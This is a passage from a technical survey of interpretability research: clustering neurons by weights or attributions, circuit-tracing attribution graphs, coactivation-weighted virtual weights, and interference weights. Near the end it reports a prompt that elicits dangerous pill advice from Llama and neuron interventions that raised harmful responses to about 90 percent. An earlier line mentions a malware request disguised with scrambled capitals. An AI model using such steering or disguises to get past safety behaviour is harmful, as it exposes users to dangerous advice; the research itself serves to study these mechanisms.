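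The gradient-based clusters scored slightly higher than the weight-based ones, even though the score uses the weights. One possible explanation is that a trained weight is its small starting value plus all its updates, so weights that repeatedly update together may also become large together. The difference may also come from the clustering algorithm, which doesn't maximize $C$ directly. A small advantage on this score is not evidence that gradients are better at finding capabilities.

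The scores for Pythia-70M, a small language model, show a problem with the measurement. $C$ was 0.601 with two clusters, but with four it was 0.240, below the chance level of 0.25, and it was also below chance with six and eight. Computing $C$ requires pairing each cluster of input neurons with a cluster of output neurons. With $k$ clusters, the average of $C$ over all possible pairings is exactly $1/k$, which is the chance level, so the best pairing can't score below it. The scores below chance must therefore have come from other pairings. This could happen because k-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily and the method runs it separately on the input and output neurons.

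### Training a network to have separate clusters

Because ordinary networks had low scores, Golechha and colleagues trained networks to have higher ones. They subtracted $C$ from the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{eff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} - \lambda\, C ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the importance of clusterability. If the method applies to several layers, their values of $C$ are added together.

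Starting from gradient-based clusters gave a slightly better initial score, but the advantage disappeared by the end of training. The researchers therefore stopped using either similarity matrix and divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. This makes sense for a network trained from scratch, since the neurons in an untrained layer are interchangeable. However, the tests on these networks show what happens when a network has to fit clusters the researchers chose in advance, so they do not compare weight-based clusters with gradient-based ones.

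The regularizer raised Pythia-70M's $C$ to 0.983 with two clusters and 0.966 with four after two more epochs (passes through the data) of training. With four equal clusters, a $C$ of 0.966 means that a typical weight inside a cluster is about nine times as large as one between clusters. In GPT-2 Small, the input matrices of the MLPs could reach a higher $C$ than the output matrices without hurting performance, except in the first layer.

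A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly while its components became almost completely clusterable. Its embeddings used waves much like those in ordinary networks, which suggests that it learned the same algorithm. The researchers did not establish whether each cluster processed its own frequencies, which would be a better test of whether the clusters performed different parts of the computation.

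Training could also raise a matrix's $C$ in a ReLU network without making the network more modular, by rescaling the neurons that take input mostly from their own cluster. The loss above does not prevent this, unlike the training method of Filan and colleagues, so the increase in $C$ alone is weak evidence that the clusters have stopped interacting.

### Whether the clusters specialize

More direct evidence comes from setting activations to zero to test whether clusters are necessary or sufficient for recognizing particular classes. The researchers did this in a small convolutional network with four clusters, trained on CIFAR-10 with the regularizer. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing trucks, and another for deer. The cluster that mattered most for ships also helped with airplanes and birds, and the researchers speculate that this is because all three have a pointed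 front.

The intact network was more than 95 percent accurate on every class. A network with a single convolutional layer of 16 channels could hardly achieve this on new images, so the accuracy was probably measured on training images. If so, some of the specialization may involve memorized images instead of a general ability to recognize a class such as trucks.

The July 2025 revision reports that CIFAR-10 clusters specialized with or without the regularizer, so their specialization is not evidence that separating the weights caused it. Specialization may not require meaningful clusters either, because the layer has only 64 neurons and removing any 16 of them will probably hurt some classes more than others. Hod and colleagues found that removing their clusters usually affected classes more evenly than removing random groups did, so comparing the CIFAR-10 clusters with random groups is important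 too.

The evidence from language models changed more between versions. In February 2025, Golechha and colleagues wrote that models trained to be modular often need only one cluster to make a prediction. They had fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text, with its MLP neurons divided into four clusters. They reported that most correct predictions needed one or two clusters in the modular model, while a large share needed three or four in a model trained without the regularizer.

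However, according to an appendix, the researchers kept one cluster at a time, and these numbers count how many of the four failed to make a given prediction on their own. A count of one therefore means that each of the other three clusters could make the prediction by itself, so none of those three is necessary. The attention heads also kept working throughout, and they may be enough to predict many easy words.

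In the July revision, about 80 percent of GPT-2's predictions could not be made by any single cluster. The researchers also tested Gemma, a family of open models from Google, on chemistry questions and found no specialization. They conclude that training for clusterability does not make clusters specialize more in particular tasks. This nearly reverses the February claim, although an appendix still contains the earlier interpretation of the GPT-2 results.

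### Smaller circuits

After the revision, the regularizer still had one benefit, which was smaller circuits for recognizing each class. The researchers found these circuits by repeatedly removing connections that don't contribute to recognizing the class. In CIFAR-10 networks trained without the regularizer, the circuits had 61.25 percent more parameters on average than in networks trained with it. The 2024 study reports increases ranging from 33.3 percent for airplanes to 90 percent for dogs. For the digits in MNIST, the increases range from 8.3 to 67.7 percent and average about 38 percent.

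Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but they may result from having fewer large weights rather than from the clusters. With four clusters, the regularizer shrinks about three quarters of a layer's weights, which leaves fewer large weights for pruning to keep. One could separate the two explanations by shrinking a random three quarters of the weights and measuring the circuits again.

### Similar weights and selected neurons in Mistral 7B

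*Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) compares weight-based clusters with task-specific neurons in two larger models, the language model Mistral 7B and the image-classification transformer ViT-Base. The study used data rather than clustering to choose the task-specific neurons, so it directly tests whether clusters made without data match a division made with it.

The weight-based clusters came from "MoEfication", a method for splitting an MLP layer into clusters of neurons so that a model can run only some of the clusters on each input. It clusters neurons with similar incoming weights, using a version of k-means that makes all clusters the same size. Each layer of Mistral had 128 clusters of 112 neurons. An edge here is the similarity between two neurons in the same layer, not the strength of a connection. Neurons with similar incoming weights tend to respond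 to the same inputs, so this similarity is close to what Lange and colleagues call an upstream measure.

To select neurons for a task, the researchers divided each neuron's average absolute activation on the task's data by its average on general data. The printed formula inverts this ratio, but the results make sense only with the ratio as described here. The researchers removed the neurons with the highest scores until accuracy on the task fell by a chosen amount (20 percent for Mistral). On average, they removed 3.4 percent of Mistral's MLP neurons.

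The selected neurons were fairly specific to their subjects. Removing the neurons selected for PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical articles, reduced accuracy on professional medicine questions to 65 percent of its original level, while accuracy on professional law questions stayed at 98 percent. Oddly, removing the neurons selected for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on European Parliament proceedings to 44 percent, while removing the neurons selected for the proceedings themselves reduced it only to 78 percent. This may be because both collections include text in languages other than English.

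The researchers then checked whether each task's neurons were concentrated in a few weight-based clusters. For every layer, they sorted the clusters by how many selected neurons they contained, plotted the cumulative total, and measured the area under the curve. The area is 1 if all the selected neurons are in one cluster and 0.5 if they are spread evenly. Each Mistral cluster would contain fewer than four selected neurons on average, so scattering the neurons at random would give an area of about 0.64. Values above 0.5 are therefore not necessarily meaningful, and the comparison with a randomly initialized model is essential.

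In both models, the selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained version than in the random one. The match was strongest in the early layers of ViT, while in Mistral it was stronger in the early and late layers than in the middle. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that clusters are easier to match with tasks close to the text or image. That would be a serious limitation for weight-based clusters, because one might expect the middle layers to contain capabilities that aren't tied to particular words or pixels.

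The overlap modestly supports using weights, but the experiment never removed a weight-based cluster, so a cluster containing many neurons selected for biology may still be unnecessary for it. Some of the pattern also exists before training. Pairs of tasks that shared many selected neurons in the trained models also tended to share many in the randomly initialized ones, probably because similar inputs activate similar neurons in any network.

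### Ablating weight-based and attribution-based clusters

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have clustered the same transformer by both weights and attributions and then ablated both sets of clusters. Researchers have tested each kind of cluster separately.

The best result for weight-based clusters comes from Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. Wang's edges are virtual weights with the correction for scale that Elhage and colleagues used. If $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream and $R$ is the matrix through which another reads, the strength of the connection is

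$$\frac{\lVert R W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F} .$$

For attention heads, both matrices are complete products such as $W_O W_V$, so these edges avoid the scale problems described earlier. Wang kept only connections that were unusually strong for their kind and the number of layers they spanned. In GPT-2 Small, this left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections between attention heads.

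Clustering this graph by modularity gave five groups of heads, one of which contained all five of the model's known induction heads. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model copy the token that followed it. Wang tested the group of 30 heads by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens. The model can predict the second half only by copying, so the drop in loss between the halves measures how well it copies.

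Replacing the outputs of all 30 heads in the group with their averages removed 94.7 percent of the model's copying ability. Doing the same to five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer removed a median of 1.9 percent. The group is therefore necessary for copying, and Wang found it without running the model on any data. The result also held in other models, up to Pythia-2.8B.

However, the five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8 percent of the ability, so any group containing them would have shown a large effect. Only the further 34 percentage points are evidence for the group's boundary. A stricter control would combine the five induction heads with 25 random ones. Wang also ablated only the group whose function was already known, and did not test whether its heads could copy without the others.

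Wang's results for neurons suggest that very strong virtual weights tend to reflect activity. For a pair of neurons, the formula gives the absolute cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. In GPT-2 Small, pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 had a median absolute correlation between activations of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This result is compatible with the near-zero correlations Li and colleagues found between weight and activity graphs, because they compared all pairs of attention heads and did not correct the weights for scale.

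Li and colleagues also found one case where shared weights clearly affected activity clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four heads share the same key and value matrices. When they clustered heads by activity, an average of 79.5 percent of each group's heads fell in the same cluster, compared with 68.5 percent after shuffling. This overlap reflects the model's architecture more than its capabilities.

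*ADAG* (2026) describes clusters of neurons from the attribution graphs of single prompts. On one prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting a cluster related to capital cities to zero changed the top answer to "Texas", with a probability of 93.4 percent. Removing a cluster related to Dallas and Texas lowered "Austin" to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Removing an inhibitory cluster raised "Austin" to 98.4 percent. Most of the other clusters had little effect on their own.

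These effects fit the clusters' labels well, but they come from the same prompt that produced the graph. A cluster that changes one answer about Austin may not be necessary for naming capitals in general. Wang's group of heads affects copying across many random sequences, but it contains a fifth of the model's heads and may do other things too. The difference between the two results cannot be attributed to the choice of edges, because the studies also used different units, tasks and ways of removing a cluster.

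## Attribution graphs and virtual weights corrected for coactivation

The graphs that *ADAG* clusters are built with a version of circuit tracing, a method Anthropic published in March 2025. Ameisen and colleagues developed it on an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, and several other groups have since reimplemented it. On a single prompt, the method gives an exact interaction-based edge between any two active units. Extending such a graph to all prompts is harder, and one attempt multiplies virtual weights by measured coactivation.

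### Features in place of neurons

The units are learned features, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. To find the features, Ameisen and colleagues train a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates all of the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads from the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ at one layer $\ell$ and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one:

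$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

JumpReLU returns its input if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. Training minimizes the squared error over all layers plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of which are active on a typical token. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million, with about 235 active.

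The older design is a per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer. When a model strengthens the same information in layer after layer, a per-layer transcoder needs a similar feature in each one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder replaces with features in layer 1. This replacement should help with clustering, since a chain of near-copies could form a tight cluster that performs only one step. However, the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the cross-layer graph does not show this.

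Replacing every MLP output with its imitation produces a replacement model. On test prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50 percent of the time. Errors accumulate across layers, so Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact "local" version for each prompt they study. As Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* explains, the local version adds the reconstruction error back to preserve the original MLP outputs. It also holds the attention patterns and normalization fixed.

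The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original. This agreement is built in, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way, and a graph of the features may not describe the network's own computation.

### The edge between two features

With attention and normalization fixed, everything between a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ is linear, and the edge is

$$A_{ts} = a_s\, w_{ts}, \qquad w_{ts} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} e_t^\top P_\ell\, d_s^{\ell} .$$

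Here $d_s^{\ell}$ is the direction that $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and $P_\ell$ is the sum over all routes between them. A step along the residual stream leaves the vector unchanged, apart from normalization. A step through an attention head multiplies it by the head's $W_O W_V$ and by the attention weight from the later token to the earlier one.

The weight $w_{ts}$ therefore changes with the prompt. Suppose $s$ has an activation of 4 on an earlier token and reaches $t$ through two heads. The first head has an attention share of 0.8 and would pass on 0.5 per unit of activation at full attention. The second has a share of 0.1 and would pass on 2. Then $w_{ts}$ is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ and the edge is $4 \times 0.6 = 2.4$. If the first head's share fell to 0.1 on another prompt, with the same activation, $w_{ts}$ would fall to 0.25 and the edge to 1.

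Routes through a third feature do not count towards the edge, because they appear in the graph as chains of edges. Stopping gradients at every feature excludes these routes. One backward pass per target then gives all its incoming edges, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes for per-layer transcoders.

The sources include features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, and error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reconstruct. Their edges add up to the target's preactivation, so a target with incoming edges of 2.4, 1.1 and −0.5 has a preactivation of 3. If its threshold is 1, it outputs 3. Removing the largest source would leave 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the output would fall by 3 rather than 2.4. An edge therefore measures a source's contribution to the target's actual preactivation, which can differ from the effect of ablating that source.

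### Pruning by indirect influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the ones that matter for the output, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and divide each edge by the total entering its target:

$$N_{ts} = \frac{\lvert A_{ts}\rvert}{\sum_{s'} \lvert A_{ts'}\rvert} .$$

They then add up paths of every length, where the strength of a path is the product of its edges:

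$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I .$$

A node's influence is the sum of its entries in $B$ for the candidate output tokens, weighted by each token's probability. Suppose the output receives 3 from $u$ and −1 from $v$, so their shares by magnitude are 0.75 and 0.25. If $x$ provides a quarter of the input to $u$ and all of the input to $v$, its influence is $0.75 \times 0.25 + 0.25 \times 1 \approx 0.44$.

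By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

The normalization also solves one of the scale problems described earlier, because rescaling a target leaves the shares of its incoming edges unchanged. However, the shares contain no information about signs or cancellation. Inputs of 10 and −9 get almost equal shares, although one raises the target's value and the other lowers it.

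### How much of the computation the features cover

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Completeness is the share of the input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the prompt tokens' influence on the output that passes only through features.

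For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.78 and 0.37 for the per-layer graph. The two transcoders had 10 million features each and explained individual nodes about equally well, but the per-layer graph contained far fewer unbroken paths. An error in any layer can break a path, so the per-layer graph's longer paths probably explain part of this gap.

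The advantage also held on average across prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that cross-layer transcoders generally did better in GPT-2 too, even with similar numbers of parameters, although per-layer transcoders were not dramatically worse.

Neither score shows whether a node is important to the original network. The scores can also be low for the prompts researchers most want to understand. In one prompt that disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what triggered the model's refusal.

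### Adding attention patterns

Freezing attention makes the edges exact, but leaves out why a head attended where it did. For example, when one sentence of a prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and the next breaks off after the word "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but doesn't show how the model picked that word out of the others.

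In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover this. A head's attention score depends on the residual streams at two positions, the query $q$ that attends and the key $k$ that it attends to. If each stream is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ with activations $a_i$, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

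$$x_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i(q)\, a_j(k)\; v_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v_j + \text{terms with errors and biases}.$$

They also need to know which heads carry each edge. For a source at position $p_s$ and a target at position $p_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

$$a_s\, a_t \left( v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s \right) \alpha^h(p_s, p_t),$$

where $\alpha^h$ is the head's attention share. This is hard to compute for transcoders because the number of routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. The researchers therefore switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. Edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and may hold only very close to the prompt in question.

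In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads matched features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. The researchers suppressed these features on the first "Sally", but only where they entered the attention scores of 3 to 10 percent of the heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

Another pair of prompts asked whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both, features on the word "banana" fed the features that led to the answer, but different heads carried the edges. One set of heads attended when the color matched the fruit, and another set when it didn't. Changing the color features that entered these heads' attention scores turned a "yes" into a "no". A graph that shows only which features affect each other would miss most of this mechanism.

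The method explains attention scores but not how competition between positions turns them into attention shares. Its results are also hard to cluster, because a feature at the query and another at the key jointly control how much a third feature can affect a fourth, and the clustering methods described earlier accept only one number for each pair of units. One alternative is to make attention part of the graph's nodes. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, a team at Fudan University has done this, and its graphs are available for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B.

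### Virtual weights between features

Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces". Such a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. They leave merging graphs from many prompts to future work.

The part of an edge that doesn't change with the prompt is the route straight along the residual stream. Leaving normalization aside, its strength per unit of activation is the virtual weight

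$$V_{ts} = e_t^\top \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\ell} ,$$

and its contribution on a given token is $a_s V_{ts}$. The rest of the edge passes through attention heads, and a graph of virtual weights leaves it out.

Building such a graph requires no data beyond the transcoder's training data. Wang draws the same contrast between the weight-based map of GPT-2 Small, which covers every channel the weights permit, and an attribution graph, which covers the channels that one prompt uses. Features could be added to the weight-based map too, since they read and write through linear transformations, as heads and neurons do.

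The largest virtual weights are often misleading. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature in the 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Its strongest connections by virtual weight included another "say a game name" feature and one for the sport Ultimate frisbee, but many others were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. Many of these are probably interference weights, because millions of features share one residual stream and even two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight.

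A broader sample supports this explanation. The researchers took 1,000 features and checked their connections on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive virtual weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active on the same token. This evidence is not conclusive, because the sample may have missed the rare tokens on which those connections matter. A later note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability site, gives more direct evidence by measuring the effect of such a weight on the loss.

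*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these interference weights as the main obstacle to a graph of the whole model. It says that avoiding them was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

### Weighting by coactivation

One solution is to average the contribution $a_s V_{ts}$ over a large dataset, counting only the tokens on which the target is active. Since $V_{ts}$ is the same on every token, it comes out of the average. The result is the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

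$$V_{ts}^{\text{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s V_{ts}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{ts} .$$

This is close to averaging the attribution graphs of many prompts, without the part that passes through attention. Unlike in other averages of attributions, positive and negative contributions cannot cancel, because feature activations are never negative and $V_{ts}$ has a fixed sign.

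ERA gives every active token the same weight, however weakly the target responds. But weak activations are often unrelated to what a feature seems to represent. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prefer a version that weights each token by the target's activation, called target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{ts}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s V_{ts}]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{ts} .$$

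Suppose the target is active on 1 percent of tokens, always with a value of 2. One source has a virtual weight of 5 but is never active when the target is, so its ERA and TWERA are both 0. Another has a virtual weight of 0.5 but a value of 3 whenever the target is active, so its ERA is 0.015 and its TWERA is 1.5. ERA is small because it averages over all tokens, including the 99 percent on which the target is inactive. TWERA divides by the target's mean activation, so rarely active targets can still have strong edges.

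ERA and TWERA also differ when the target's strength varies. If a target has a value of 1 on half of its active tokens and 9 on the other half, a source active only on the weak half has the same ERA as an equally active source on the strong half, but a ninth of the TWERA.

For the game feature, ranking connections by TWERA kept the other game feature and the Ultimate frisbee feature and removed many unrelated ones. The researchers judged many more of the top connections to be interpretable, but they reported this for only one feature and did not compare the two rankings by ablating their connections.

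TWERA also changes which connections look important among those that remain. Many pairs with extremely small virtual weights have a high TWERA, so Ameisen and colleagues conclude that TWERA relies heavily on coactivation and does more than remove interference. *Circuit Insights* (2025) similarly criticizes TWERA because it can differ greatly from the transcoder's weights and depends on the dataset.

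TWERA's dependence on data is a flaw if the graph is meant to map everything the weights permit, but that dependence is necessary in a graph of what the network does on that data. A tiny virtual weight may also reflect only the scale of the source. Multiplying the second source's activation by 100 and dividing its output directions by 100 would reduce its virtual weight from 0.5 to 0.005 but leave its TWERA at 1.5. A high TWERA is more suspicious for a feature that is active almost everywhere, because such a feature will be active alongside nearly every target.

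Inhibition is a more serious problem. Like coactivation in the six-unit network, TWERA assigns zero strength to a connection whose source reliably silences its target. It also underweights partial inhibition, because it gives more weight to tokens on which the target stayed strongly active.

This kind of inhibition matters in real models. In Haiku, for example, features for well-known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. These features are inactive when the model knows the answer, so neither an ordinary attribution graph nor a coactivation filter would include them. To see the circuit, Ameisen and colleagues had to compare prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin".

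### Restricting the graph to one task

Another way to reduce interference is to keep the virtual weights unchanged but include only features that are active on one task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition. They ran the prompt "calc: a+b=" for every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, which gave 10,000 prompts, and kept the features active on at least 10 of them. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features.

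Most of the remaining connections made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers being added connect to "lookup table" features, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These connect to features for properties of the sum, such as ending in 5. Arithmetic makes the connections easier to check, because researchers can plot a feature's activation on every possible problem.

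This filter uses data to choose the units, but the edges are measured from the weights alone. Unlike TWERA, it doesn't require two features to be active on the same prompt, so it can keep an inhibitory connection as long as the target is active on some other addition problem. It can also keep interference between two addition features that are never active together. Someone must also choose the task in advance, so a graph of this kind can show how a capability works but can't be used to discover which capabilities a model has.

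The transcoder may also affect what the graph shows. Lindsey and colleagues note that other research found transformers representing numbers on a helix and adding them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs of the same task show lookup tables instead. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure because they are trained to preserve information but not geometry.

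### Grouping features by hand

Even after pruning, a graph can have hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this completion, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merged such features into "supernodes".

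They grouped the features by hand. Depending on the prompt, the features in a group were active in similar contexts, had similar effects on the output or had similar edges. They also tried clustering features by output direction and by the graph's adjacency matrix, but found that no automated method could produce the range of groups they needed.

This result is discouraging for edge-based clustering, though it comes without numbers and partly reflects a different goal. Clustering by edges groups units that affect each other strongly, while a supernode groups units with the same role. The three "digital" features may have few edges between them and strong edges to a later "say D" feature. A clustering with a low n-cut would put all four together, combining two steps of the computation. That could be an advantage for finding a whole capability, since a capability normally needs every step.

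Interventions on the handmade groups did reveal separate parts of a computation. For 36+59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. The researchers set the features for a final 6 to the negative of their normal values. This suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the paths for the sum's size mostly intact. The answer changed from 95 to 98, so its first digit stayed correct.

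### Automating the groups

Annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours, so several groups have tried to automate the work. The simplest method ignores the edges. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes.

They compared the results with human-made supernodes for 15 graphs of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Given a description of a supernode, a language model had to pick out the one feature in ten that belonged to it. It succeeded 81 percent of the time for automated supernodes of about the same size as the human-made ones, 67 percent for the human-made ones and 22 percent for random groups. This test favors the automated supernodes because the method forms them from the same kind of descriptions. In a test that used text samples instead, both kinds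 scored about 82 percent.

Patel and colleagues also tested the method on 100 questions that need an intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. In 97 cases, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these supernodes lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activations raised it. But on arithmetic, the groups were too coarse to show the known structure.

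*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to several related prompts. Fixed rules sort the features into roles, such as detecting "Texas" or promoting "Austin", and features with the same role and name form a supernode. A June 2026 revision reports 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. Each suppresses the supernodes for one entity and amplifies those for another to test whether the model's answer changes to match the second.

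Amplifying the automated supernodes changed the answer to Austin in 40 cases, with Dallas as the target and the other 49 states as sources. Amplifying the human supernodes for Dallas did so in 38 cases, and amplifying random features from the same layers never did. Features chosen by their influence in the graph worked in at most 6 cases, even when about 100 were used. Influence alone therefore seems to be a poor guide to which features belong together.

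Swaps using the automated supernodes succeeded for 72.8 percent of the 2,450 ordered pairs of states, compared with 0.7 percent for random features. When the task was naming a painting's artist, they succeeded for only 18.9 percent of pairs. These figures count the best result for each pair after trying several combinations of supernodes and strengths, and the random features had the same advantage. Some of the amplified features also promote the answer directly, so a successful swap doesn't prove that a supernode carries out the reasoning that leads to the answer.

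In three of the four domains, random features used as a control suppressed the original answer more than the labelled supernodes did, without steering the model towards the target. In an ablation study, a drop in the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the ablated group has a specific function.

*ADAG* is the closest of the three to clustering by interaction-based edges. For every neuron, it computes how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each candidate output. Two neurons count as similar only if both sets of contributions match, so the measure combines what Lange and colleagues call upstream and downstream similarity. *ADAG* averages this similarity over the prompts on which both neurons appear, then applies spectral clustering with a number of clusters chosen by hand.

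Requiring both profiles to match helped keep opposing neurons apart. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons in the same cluster had opposite effects on every output, compared with 10.3 percent of pairs with k-means on the combined profiles. But the silhouette score, which is 1 for perfectly separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.19.

*ADAG* also tested a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about pills. It traced 150 variants of the prompt and divided the neurons into 20 clusters. Without intervention, 28 percent of the responses were harmful. Zeroing a cluster of 13 neurons related to pill safety raised this to 88 percent, and doubling their activations lowered it to 20 percent. Zeroing a cluster of 23 neurons that responded to the word "ridiculous" lowered the harmful share to 12 percent, and doubling their activations raised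 it to 90 percent.

Effects in both directions are better evidence than a single ablation, but the results include no comparison with random clusters of the same size. Zeroing the pill-safety cluster also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5 to 21 percent. Zeroing a third cluster, of 51 neurons, eliminated harmful responses, but the researchers think it handles instruction following in general. A large effect on harmful advice therefore does not show that a cluster is specific to that behavior.

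## Large weights without effect in a one-layer transformer

Coactivation statistics suggest that many large virtual weights are unused, but they don't measure how a weight affects the model's predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this effect by removing single virtual weights from a trained transformer and recording how the loss changed. This is probably the most direct test so far of whether a large weight has a function.

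The measurement comes from the toy networks of Olah and colleagues. The more realistic of these must pass 128 inputs through 16 dimensions and reproduce a sparse set of connections that the researchers chose in advance. They looked for settings in which real and interference weights overlap in size, as they seem to in language models. If the weights didn't overlap, one could ignore the small ones. Olah and colleagues define interference either as the difference between the actual virtual weights and ideal ones, or as the weights whose removal does not raise the loss. Turner and colleagues use the loss-based definition.

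### A transformer with every connection written out

The model has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 neurons. It has about 2.9 million parameters and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. The researchers trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. They left out normalization, so each virtual weight is a fixed number.

A transcoder with 4,096 features replaces the MLP so that the connections can be written out. The other units are the 4,096 vocabulary tokens, 1,024 text positions and 4,096 output logits. Six families of virtual weights connect the units. The number of weights in each family depends on the number of units it connects, and families that involve attention have a separate set of weights for each head.

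| Family | What each weight connects | Weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens→Logits | The current token or position to a logit | 21.0 |
| Features→Logits | A feature to a logit | 16.8 |
| Tokens→OV→Logits | An attended token or position to a logit, through one head | 83.9 |
| Tokens→Features | The current token or position to a feature | 21.0 |
| Tokens→OV→Features | An attended token or position to a feature, through one head | 83.9 |
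| QK | Two tokens or positions, setting how much one attends to the other in one head | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters. With the transcoder's errors added back, the expanded model computes exactly what the original does. But the virtual weights can't vary independently, because they are all products of the same few matrices. Training may therefore make one virtual weight large as a side effect of making another useful.

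The Tokens→Logits family is the cleanest place to look for large weights without effect. Its units are the vocabulary, so no one has to identify the right features first. Their scale is fixed, because a token is either present or absent and the logits directly determine the output probabilities. The one remaining freedom is that adding the same number to all of a token's weights leaves those probabilities unchanged.

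### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each virtual weight two scores. Effectiveness estimates how much removing the weight would change the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. It is a second-order approximation of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big] .$$

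Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each logit on input $x$. The variance is taken over the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its output probability $p$. A weight that leads to a single logit $j$ adds $s w$ to it, where $s$ is the activation of the source, so the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big] .$$

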